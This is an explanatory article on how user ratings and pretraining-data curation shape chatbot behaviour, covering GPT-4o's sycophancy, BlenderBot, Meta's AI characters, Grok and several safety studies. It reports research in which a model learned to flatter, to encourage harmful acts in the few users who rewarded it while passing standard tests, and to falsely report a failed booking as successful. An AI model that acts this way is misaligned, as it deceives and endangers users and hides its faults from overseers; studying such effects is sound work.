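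The two accounts leave it unclear how new the thumbs signal was. The first describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of OpenAI's normal practice, while the second says the update added a reward based on them. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

OpenAI promised to hold back releases over behaviour problems. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more influence, let some volunteers try new versions early and announce even small updates with their known limitations, but it did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

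The earlier GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. Subscribers protested, and OpenAI restored their access within days, then withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Most of the messages in the 19 harmed users' chat logs came from conversations with GPT-4o, so its problems probably extended beyond a few days in April.

### How weights can reverse a preference

OpenAI didn't publish how much weight it gave each reward signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't check whether the thumbs signal was decisive. An example with invented numbers can still show how it could have been.

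Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.8 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.4 and the thumbs reward 0.6, the candid reply gains 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40 and the flattering one gains 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The flattering reply gets the higher combined score, even though the gap in the main reward was larger before weighting.

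| Weight of the thumbs reward | Candid reply's score | Flattering reply's score | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 3.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 60% |

The last column applies the RLHF formula with β = 0.2 to a model that gave each reply half the time before this training. The flattering reply starts to score higher than the candid one when the thumbs reward has a weight of about 0.56. At a weight of 0.4, the candid reply still scores higher, but flattery is already about 30 times as common as it would be without the thumbs reward.

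The table also suggests how several changes could each pass their own test but fail when combined. Suppose three changes each move 0.2 of the weight from the main reward to a signal that favours flattery by 0.8. Any one of them leaves flattery at 3.9%, which a small trial could easily miss, but all three together raise it to 60%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses such shifts formally. It defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed, so mistakes the model would make anyway don't count. For the RLHF formula, a short calculation gives the effect of loosening the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one:

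$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, g)$$

Here $g$ is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for any other, so $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is the share of sycophantic replies to a given prompt. The covariance between reward and sycophancy, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,g)$, is positive if sycophantic replies earn more reward on average than the rest. Sycophancy therefore grows even if they earn only slightly more, and harder training makes it grow further. The developer can avoid this by checking before training whether the combined reward is higher on average for sycophantic replies, which requires somebody other than the users to label which replies are sycophantic.

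### What Meta learned from BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, as a public research demo, partly to collect feedback. It soon produced embarrassing replies. Information Age (2022) reports that it called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "too creepy and manipulative", claimed that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, said the offensive replies were painful to see but that public testing was necessary. She said users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

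Those flag rates made the chatbot look better than it was. When hired raters later judged a sample of its replies, they found 1.1% inappropriate, about ten times the rate at which users had flagged them. Most people who see a bad reply don't press a button, and 69% of BlenderBot's users never rated anything. Xu and colleagues also had three raters judge replies that users had already rated, and took the majority verdict:

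| User's rating | Share of replies that raters judged bad |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 10.3% |
| None | 17.5% |
| Thumbs down, "other" | 29.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 46.8% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 54.2% |
| Thumbs down, off-topic | 61.6% |

Replies that got a thumbs-down with a specific reason were roughly three times as likely to be bad, though raters saw nothing wrong with nearly half of the replies users had called inappropriate. A thumbs-up was less informative, since raters judged 89.7% of those replies good, compared with 82.5% of replies users hadn't rated.

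Meta then trained an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. It built a reward model that labels any reply good or bad, and used it to label the many replies nobody had rated. It trained the chatbot to imitate the good replies and applied a method called Cringe loss to the bad ones, which makes each word of a bad reply less likely relative to another word the model might have used there. It then had the new model generate replies, labelled those too and trained again, for three rounds in all.

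A reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings agreed with the hired raters' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. A model trained on the raters' own labels agreed 88.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many examples, and combining the two sources raised agreement to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the raters, because their judgements were also used as the test. Still, it suggests that users' ratings add little once a developer has a good set of paid labels.

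The final chatbot was clearly better than BlenderBot 3. Raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%. Users of the public demo liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. These gains don't show that users' ratings alone can repair a chatbot, because the reward model also learned from hired raters and existing safety datasets. In an experiment on a smaller version, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant improvement.

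Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't make the smaller version safer either. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2% of its replies were safe before training on the reward model's good and bad labels, and 59.8% afterwards. Xu and colleagues suggest that the labels mixed safety with many other qualities, and that some of the "good" replies were unsafe.

Writing example replies for the unsafe cases worked much better. The researchers trained the chatbot to answer them by politely declining to discuss the topic, which made over 99% of its replies safe in the same conversations. When they used a single stock refusal, the chatbot gave it far too often. They fixed this by varying the wording and marking the refusal as a bad reply in harmless conversations.

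### Learning from what users do

Few users press rating buttons, so developers also use implicit signals, such as whether a user writes back. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested several in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using BlenderBot's released conversations. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict which replies would produce it. They then had a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and kept the one the classifier scored highest. Raters compared the chosen replies with the ordinary ones, and an automated grader checked them for faults.

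| Signal used to choose the reply | Raters preferred the new reply / the ordinary one | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User writes back | 32% / 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | 43% / 31% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | 36.5% / 27% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Raters did not prefer the replies chosen to make users write back, and choosing them seems to have made the chatbot more provocative, since people do answer insults. Choosing replies that would make users joyful halved the share of controversial replies. The percentages appear to be based on about 200 replies per signal, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects such as injustice. Users may also be joyful simply because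 the chatbot flattered them.

Chai Research deliberately trained for engagement. Its app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that learned from signs such as whether users kept writing or asked for a different reply. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. In A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of new users who came back, by more than 30%.

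That is a strong commercial result, but a longer conversation isn't necessarily better for the user. Retention has the same problem, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot also returns after a month. This matters for OpenAI's plan to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily. OpenAI would need to measure whether users are better off, and it can't learn that from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or their return visits.

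Meta's later paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Although Meta openly aims for engagement, trained raters' preferences supplied the main reward, because the researchers found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the signals they tried, they kept only predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuations of the chat, and used them only to select example replies for fine-tuning. They call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

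Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement. The exception was version 12, which reduced the depth of engagement among real users by 2.9%. A reward model trained on conversations from real use had scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but a second one, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most other versions. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models' rates, as a warning that the chatbot has learned to exploit the score.

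### Users who mislabel on purpose

Tay's users fed it racist phrases, and users who rate replies with thumbs buttons can do similar damage by approving abusive replies and flagging harmless ones. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of BlenderBot's conversations as adversarial, meaning that its safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Much of the feedback in these conversations still seems sincere. Raters agreed that 80.9% of the replies these users liked were good, compared with 91.7% in ordinary conversations.

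To reduce the effect of bad ratings, Meta trained a model on some of its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, used it to predict the rest, and removed users who disagreed with the predictions too often. This raised the accuracy of the reward model trained on the ratings from 80.7% to 82.0%. The method relies on honest users outnumbering the others. If enough trolls coordinate, the model learns to predict their ratings, and the method removes honest users instead.

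In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) has several users rate each reply and then applies latent class analysis, a statistical method that infers the hidden correct label from the pattern of answers. In his experiments, this recovered the labels with high accuracy when the trolls were consistent, even when they were the majority. A troll who reverses every label provides as much information as an honest user once the developer knows the labels are reversed, but a troll who clicks at random provides none.

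The method has practical limits. Normally only one user sees a given chatbot reply, so the developer would have to show it to others. The pattern of answers can also divide users into two opposing camps, and the developer cannot tell which is honest without knowing something more, such as the correct labels of a few replies. The method would also have helped little with GPT-4o, whose users presumably gave their thumbs-ups sincerely.

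### Learning to manipulate the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They then trained the model on these ratings with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization and repeated the process with the new model's conversations.

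Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. In another test, the model tried to book a flight, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations reward harmful encouragement. The model still learned to encourage those users, whom it could recognise from details in the conversation, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Such a model could easily pass an A/B test, because both groups would rate it highly. It also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

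Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but not reliably. In the booking test, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

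No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on such ratings can produce but doesn't measure how often this happens in products. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion weights, showed similar effects. Persuasive replies can also fool hired raters, but a model usually has no information about the rater who will grade it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses as it can to a user's during a conversation.

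### Do users want flattery?

The case against user ratings would be weaker if people disliked flattery, and some evidence suggests they dislike large amounts of it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving. Some first discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that didn't, and the gap for the sycophantic chatbot was 59 points.

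Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot's advice was one-sided, but on average it still moved people away from their initial leanings, apparently because it contained useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the opposite.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Users may like about as much sycophancy as they now get, and so reward a model for reaching that level but not for going far beyond it. The participants were also making economic decisions in an experiment, where good advice has obvious value. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her friends have betrayed her may want something other than good advice.

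For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many people found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, and about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concerns, for example that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation and found it comforting. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

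Their finding is a reason to be kind in such conversations, but also not to train on these users' ratings. The people who most value affirmation overlap with those it can harm most, as the delusional conversations with GPT-4o showed. Even if these users honestly rate how a reply felt, training on their thumbs-up may teach the model to endorse a delusion.

Warning users about flattery wouldn't make their ratings reliable. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who reason perfectly from the evidence and suspect the chatbot is sycophantic, but don't know how much. On average they learned roughly how sycophantic it was, but some still became convinced of false beliefs. They quickly distrusted an extremely sycophantic chatbot, so a moderately sycophantic one may be more dangerous. Real people reason less well than these simulated users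 and would presumably have more trouble deciding which replies deserve a thumbs-down.

### Ratings that find faults

User feedback is much more useful for finding faults than as a training target. OpenAI monitored user feedback among other signals, and recognised a problem that its tests had missed after only two days of real use. A developer looking for faults can read complaints and decide what they mean, whereas a reward signal built from the same users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings goes into training without anyone checking the reasons for them.

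BlenderBot's figures suggest that raters would find bad replies faster by reading the ones users had flagged. They would find about 175 bad replies in 1,000 unrated ones, but about 616 in 1,000 that users had flagged as off-topic. The raters' verdicts would go into training instead of the users' flags, so mistaken or malicious flags would waste some of the raters' time but wouldn't teach the chatbot anything false.

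Conversations from real use also reveal faults that hired raters would not think to look for. Meta found that its AI characters often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. It collected examples of the failure, and additional comparisons from raters because its reward model favoured English replies. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. Meta also retrained BlenderBot's safety filter on labelled conversations from the public demo. The filter's score at recognising unsafe messages in such conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old filter was at a disadvantage in this test because it had been running during the demo, so the unsafe messages that remained were ones it had missed.

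Flags are least useful for sycophancy, because few people report a reply that pleases them. Some of the Reddit users tested for it by presenting a bad business idea as their own, or by pretending to be somebody else and asking again. A developer can run the same tests on a large scale, and can also have raters grade a sample of the replies that users liked most. For BlenderBot, about one in ten of the liked replies was bad. If the share of bad replies among the liked ones and the number of thumbs-ups both rise after an update, the developer has good reason to suspect that flattery is raising the ratings.

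## Would better training data have done more than later grading?

In June 2025, a few weeks before Grok praised Hitler, Elon Musk complained that there was "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, he planned to use the next Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors. xAI would then retrain on the result. After the July incident, he blamed the base model again and promised to train its successor on more carefully selected text.

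Experiments on models far smaller than leading chatbots give the idea some support. When researchers prepared the pretraining text with safety in mind, the models kept refusing harmful requests even after later training that made ordinary models comply. But just deleting the bad text made one model slightly less safe, and most of the benefit came from text the researchers had rewritten, labelled or added.

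### Was Grok's training data to blame?

Musk had previously blamed the training data for a different fault. When the internet personality Jordan Peterson complained that Grok gave him "woke" answers, Musk said that it had learned from the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. Text with less of what Musk considers woke doesn't necessarily contain less antisemitism. In June he also asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, and Axios found Holocaust denial among the suggestions. Selecting text requires a standard for what to keep, as grading requires a rating guide, and a bad standard can do damage at either stage. Musk later conceded that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both woke and antisemitic answers, as Private Eye reports.

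The July posts probably had a more immediate cause than pretraining. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, xAI blamed its system prompt, and Musk spoke of a "system prompt regression". The blogger thezvi wrote in *No, Grok, No* that, by all reports, the fault affected Grok's public account on X but not the private version. If both used the same base model, as seems likely, that model's training data can't explain the difference.

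Outside observers mostly suspected the later stages of training. thezvi doubted that the added line about politically incorrect claims could have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and thought fine-tuning was the most likely explanation. Experts cited by The American Prospect (2025) thought Musk was almost certainly using custom RLHF, system prompt changes, or both to move Grok to the right. Pretraining still matters, because a prompt can only bring out what a model has learned. But xAI said that Grok had echoed extremist posts in the threads it was answering, and cleaner training data would not have removed those posts.

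It is not publicly known whether xAI carried out Musk's plan or whether it helped. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). System cards also cover training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish them, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. A year later xAI announced Grok 4.5, which it described as built for coding and "knowledge work" and trained alongside the coding company Cursor (PYMNTS, *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*). xAI doesn't appear to have published any test of whether more selective data made Grok less offensive, so the evidence has to come from research models.

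### Four ways to prepare the text

Upstream data curation means changing the pretraining text to shape how the model later behaves. A developer can remove, rewrite, label or add text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used all four methods on one collection of web pages.

The researchers first had to find the harmful pages. They had a version of GPT-4 score a sample from 0 (harmless) to 5, and trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these scores. The classifier and a larger model both scored the pages, and each page received the higher score. This catches more harmful pages, but it also marks more harmless ones as harmful.

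The simplest method is to remove everything that scores above 0. It's also the crudest, because it may remove both a post that praises the Holocaust and a history of it.

Rewriting keeps the subject but changes how the text treats it. One page in the collection showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short caption and some leftover website text. A model with 8 billion weights turned this into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and why they were wrong. In the excerpt the researchers reproduce, the date becomes "a long time ago" and Duluth is not mentioned, so rewriting can also lose facts. The researchers produced about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of such text.

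Labelling leaves the harmful page in the collection but inserts copies of a special marker at random places in it, with the markers amounting to 5% of the page's length. Harmless pages never contain the marker, so the model learns to predict it near harmful text. When the chatbot writes, the developer can then use a search method called SafeBeam, which drafts several continuations at once and, at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker.

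Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) described an early version of this idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored pretraining text by how well it matched human preferences and trained models to predict text given its score. A developer could then ask for high-scoring text. These models were less toxic than ones that had only been fine-tuned, according to Maini and colleagues, but had only around 100 million weights.

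The last method adds examples of the conduct the developer wants. Maini and colleagues turned the worst pages, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and another politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests something else. They then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles that discuss the ethics of the request. Pretraining on this material exposes a model to many refusals before its training as an assistant begins.

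### Does the benefit last?

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the text. Before post-training, the ordinary base model complied with 44% of harmful prompts, while the model trained on prepared text complied with 11%. All models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the differences nearly disappeared. A developer who tested the models only then would have concluded that the expensive pretraining on prepared text had been unnecessary.

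The differences returned when the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmless pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
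| The same, plus labels | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues describe the rates before the mathematics training as near zero, but they also write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, which implies that it started at about 10%. Even from 10%, that is a large rise after a small amount of harmless training, and it matters to any developer who keeps updating a chatbot after release.

Adding the labels lowered the rate by about 12 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 5.1 for moral education, although the researchers credit moral education with the largest gain. The labels also had to be in the pretraining text. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training.

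Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on harmless pages did badly because it hadn't learned how to respond to harmful material. This is plausible, though a difference of 5 points between two models is weak evidence for it. Their reports on over-refusal, which means declining or hedging on harmless requests, also differ. The introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness, but their test on 300 harmless but suspicious-looking requests found no such effect.

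The experiment supports the narrow claim that refusals learned by imitation last longer when the pretraining text has prepared the model for them. It does not compare better data with human grading, because its post-training consisted of imitating example replies and no raters graded the models' replies.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested when to introduce the prepared text. Each model had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens of text. One model trained on prepared text from the start. Two others trained only on harmless pages for the first 20% and 60% of pretraining, respectively, and another trained only on harmless pages throughout.

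With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on harmless pages was the least safe, and the models that switched to prepared text at 20% or 60% were the safest. After training on mathematics, switching at 20% gave the best results. These results confirm that harmless text alone prepares a model less well than rewritten text and refusals. They don't show whether it is worse than ordinary web text, because none of the four models was trained on that.

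The best timing depends on how the developer plans to use the model. With SafeBeam, the models did best when trained on labelled text from the start, probably because they had longer to learn what the marker meant. But against jailbreaks that an algorithm had optimised for each model, a late start worked better with SafeBeam and made no clear difference without it.

Training only on harmless pages also seems to have left the model with less knowledge. It answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on prepared text from the start. Their averages over seven ability tests were closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%. Missing facts may not fully explain the trivia gap, since the prepared text was also cleaner and more educational than most of the web.

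None of this is a quick repair. Even a developer that had saved a copy of the model from 60% of the way through pretraining would have to repeat the remaining 40% and all of the post-training.

### Refusals that wear away under preference training

After teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, developers usually train it for other qualities, such as helpfulness. This later training can cause refusal erosion, meaning the model refuses harmful requests less often. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether the last text used in pretraining affects the amount of refusal erosion.

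Researchers made six copies of a model with 1 billion weights, already trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One got ordinary web pages, and another got safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. The other four got differently filtered web pages, mathematics, synthetic educational text, or writing about values and how AI systems should behave. All six then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse, and the same direct preference optimization (DPO) on 60,000 pairs of replies.

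After fine-tuning, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. DPO then lowered the web copy's rate by 32.2 percentage points, to about 57%, and the safety copy's by 24.0 points, to about 64%. The safety text made the refusal rate fall less during DPO, though it had not raised the rate beforehand.

The pairs of replies rewarded helpfulness, and a refusal seldom looks like the more helpful reply. This can weaken refusal even if few of the pairs involve a harmful request, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. But a preference for helpful replies can't be the only cause. When Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. Both learned the arithmetic about equally well.

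The safety text helped only if it came last. In a separate test, two copies read the same safety text and the same filtered web pages in opposite orders:

| Collection of harmful requests | Points of refusal lost, safety text first | Points of refusal lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 50.7 | 34.8 |

The kind of text mattered too. The writing about values and AI conduct contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did, yet it gave no consistent protection, so the model trained on the safety text was probably doing more than repeating phrases from it. Synthetic educational text helped on some tests. Lu and colleagues found nothing inside the model that explained these results. This may be because their tests recorded only each model's most likely reply. A model that barely favours refusing and one that strongly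 favours it would then look the same after fine-tuning, but the first would stop refusing sooner.

The result held up in a second family of models, where the web copy lost 25.3 points and the safety copy 10.5, although the two started from less similar rates. It also held up when the researchers replaced the original pairs, which an AI model had scored, with votes from people comparing chatbots' replies, so using human preferences doesn't prevent refusal erosion.

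A larger problem for developers is that the protection fades as the model is trained on more text beforehand. At 49 billion tokens, the 500 million tokens of safety text made up about 1% of the model's training text and preserved 9.1 points of refusal on the full set of test prompts. At 504 billion tokens they preserved about 3 points, but results varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero. At 4 trillion they preserved about half a point. Restoring the 1% share at that stage would take some 40 billion tokens of safety text. Lu and colleagues had 219 million different tokens, so developers would have to repeat the same material more than 180 times or have much more written.

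The safety copy also refused more harmless requests than the web copy and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' replies were. The model had kept a general tendency to refuse, which is less useful than being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Removing knowledge and shaping manners

Removing text works best when a developer wants a model not to know something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data. When the researchers later tried to teach the models this knowledge, the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by post-training. A filtered model can't recall information it never read, but it can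 still use that information if a user pastes it into the conversation.

Deleting documents from the training data works for specialised knowledge because relatively few documents contain it and most users never need it. It is less suited to correcting bad manners. Insults are made of ordinary words, and a chatbot must have learned a good deal about antisemitism to recognise a coded antisemitic question and answer it well. A model that had never read about suicide would respond poorly to someone who hinted at it. For these faults, the developer wants the model to understand the material but behave differently, so explaining the material makes more sense than deleting it.

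Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make the strongest case against deleting toxic text from training data. They pretrained models with about 1 billion weights on mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. This made toxicity easier to suppress afterwards by adjusting the model's internal state as it generated text. With that adjustment, models trained on some toxic text could end up less toxic than models trained on none, with less damage to their other abilities.

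Consistent with this, Sam and colleagues found that the internal states of models trained on the prepared text earlier separated safe from harmful text more clearly, especially when the prepared text included labels. Labelling may therefore provide much of the benefit that Li and colleagues found in toxic text, without presenting that text to the model as normal. Neither experiment tested whether models that represent toxicity more clearly also respond better to raters' grades.

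Filters can also remove more of some groups' writing than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a popular collection of web pages whose makers had dropped every page containing a banned word. This removed about 42% of the pages in African American English but only about 6% of those in White American English. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that models detoxified by such means became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Newer classifiers judge whole passages and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they still need to be checked, because users who write in an affected dialect would get a worse chatbot without knowing why.

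Adding text can shape a model's behaviour more directly. Tice and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding stories of badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding text about well-behaved AI reduced their score on a test of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. The effect shrank after post-training but did not disappear. This seems to conflict slightly with Lu's finding that writing about AI conduct did not protect refusals, but the two experiments used different texts and amounts and measured different things, so both results may be right.

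The two kinds of repair act on different parts of the RLHF formula. Curation changes a reply's old probability, and grading changes its reward. Suppose that better text would have cut a bad reply's starting frequency from 2% to 0.5%, about the same factor of four as between the base models of Maini and colleagues. With $\beta = 1$:

| Starting frequency of the bad reply | After training, if its reward is 3 below the alternative | After training, if its reward is 3 above the alternative |
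|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 0.025% | 9% |

If the grades are good, the effects of better pretraining text and later grading multiply, and users see a quarter as many bad replies as with grading alone. But if the grades reward the fault, better pretraining text only reduces the damage. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was probably such a case, and cleaner web text would hardly have prevented it.

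For Grok, curation could have helped more. A model that had learned to explain or reject extremist posts might not have echoed them so readily when prompted to match a thread's tone. Roon, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, thought that good fine-tuning data could also have changed Grok's politics without such accidents, and suggested starting with thousands of tasteful replies to touchy questions. Fine-tuning on these would be much faster than training a new base model. But Roon's view is only an opinion, and the experiments with mathematics training suggest that a model can soon lose what it learns from fine-tuning.

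### Grading and curation side by side

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence and used to work at Twitter, told Axios that changing Grok's training data would be "fairly expensive". For a large model, the main expense is repeating the pretraining, and preparing the text is a small part. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 calculations per weight for each token and generating text takes about 2. Writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-weight model therefore takes about a quarter of the computing needed to train a 1.7-billion-weight model on 600 billion tokens. If the model being trained has 100 times as many weights and the text stays the same, the share falls to about 0.3%. A developer can avoid repeating the pretraining only by preparing the text before it knows which faults the public will find.

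| | Grading replies after pretraining | Curating the pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | How often the model gives replies it is already able to give, including their tone | What the model knows, and how likely each kind of reply is before post-training |
| Speed | Weeks to months | Months or longer, since post-training has to follow |
| Main cost | Raters' time, including that of experts | Repeating pretraining, plus scoring and rewriting the text |
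| Resistance to later training | Little direct evidence; refusals learned by imitation fell by 24 to 32 points under DPO in Lu's two main copies | Better in small models; in Lu's experiment the benefit nearly vanished at 4 trillion tokens |
| Side effects | Over-refusal, losses on other tasks, and flattery if the grades reward it | Lost facts and dialects if the developer deletes text; over-refusal in Lu's safety copy |
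| Largest model tested | 175 billion weights in InstructGPT, and commercial chatbots of undisclosed size | 6.9 billion weights in the controlled comparisons described here |

No developer appears to have published a comparison of better training data and later grading on one of the most capable chatbots. To run this comparison, a developer would have to pretrain two full-sized models, one on ordinary text and one on prepared text, and give both the same human grading. It would also need to retest them after several routine updates, because the models in the small experiments looked almost identical until they had further training.

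## Why do corrections by rating miss faults, wear off or cause new ones?

Even careful raters with a good rating guide can leave a chatbot with serious faults. Raters never see most of the rare faults, and training on their grades may suppress a behaviour while leaving its source in the model. They sometimes reward replies that only sound right, and a correction can go too far and make the chatbot refuse harmless requests. Grades on single replies also reveal little about what a chatbot will do when it carries out long tasks on a computer. The evidence for these problems is uneven, and one of the best-known experiments has serious flaws.

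### Rare faults escape the sample

If a chatbot encourages a delusion in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, raters who read 5,000 conversations picked at random have about a 39% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.9999^5,000). If 900 million people each had one conversation a week, about 90,000 conversations a week would contain it.

A clean sample still gives some information. If the fault occurs with probability $p$, then $n$ random conversations are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, the developer needs a sample so large that this probability is at most 5%:

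$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Rate of the fault | Chance that 5,000 random conversations contain it | Clean conversations needed to put the rate below this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | about 300,000 |

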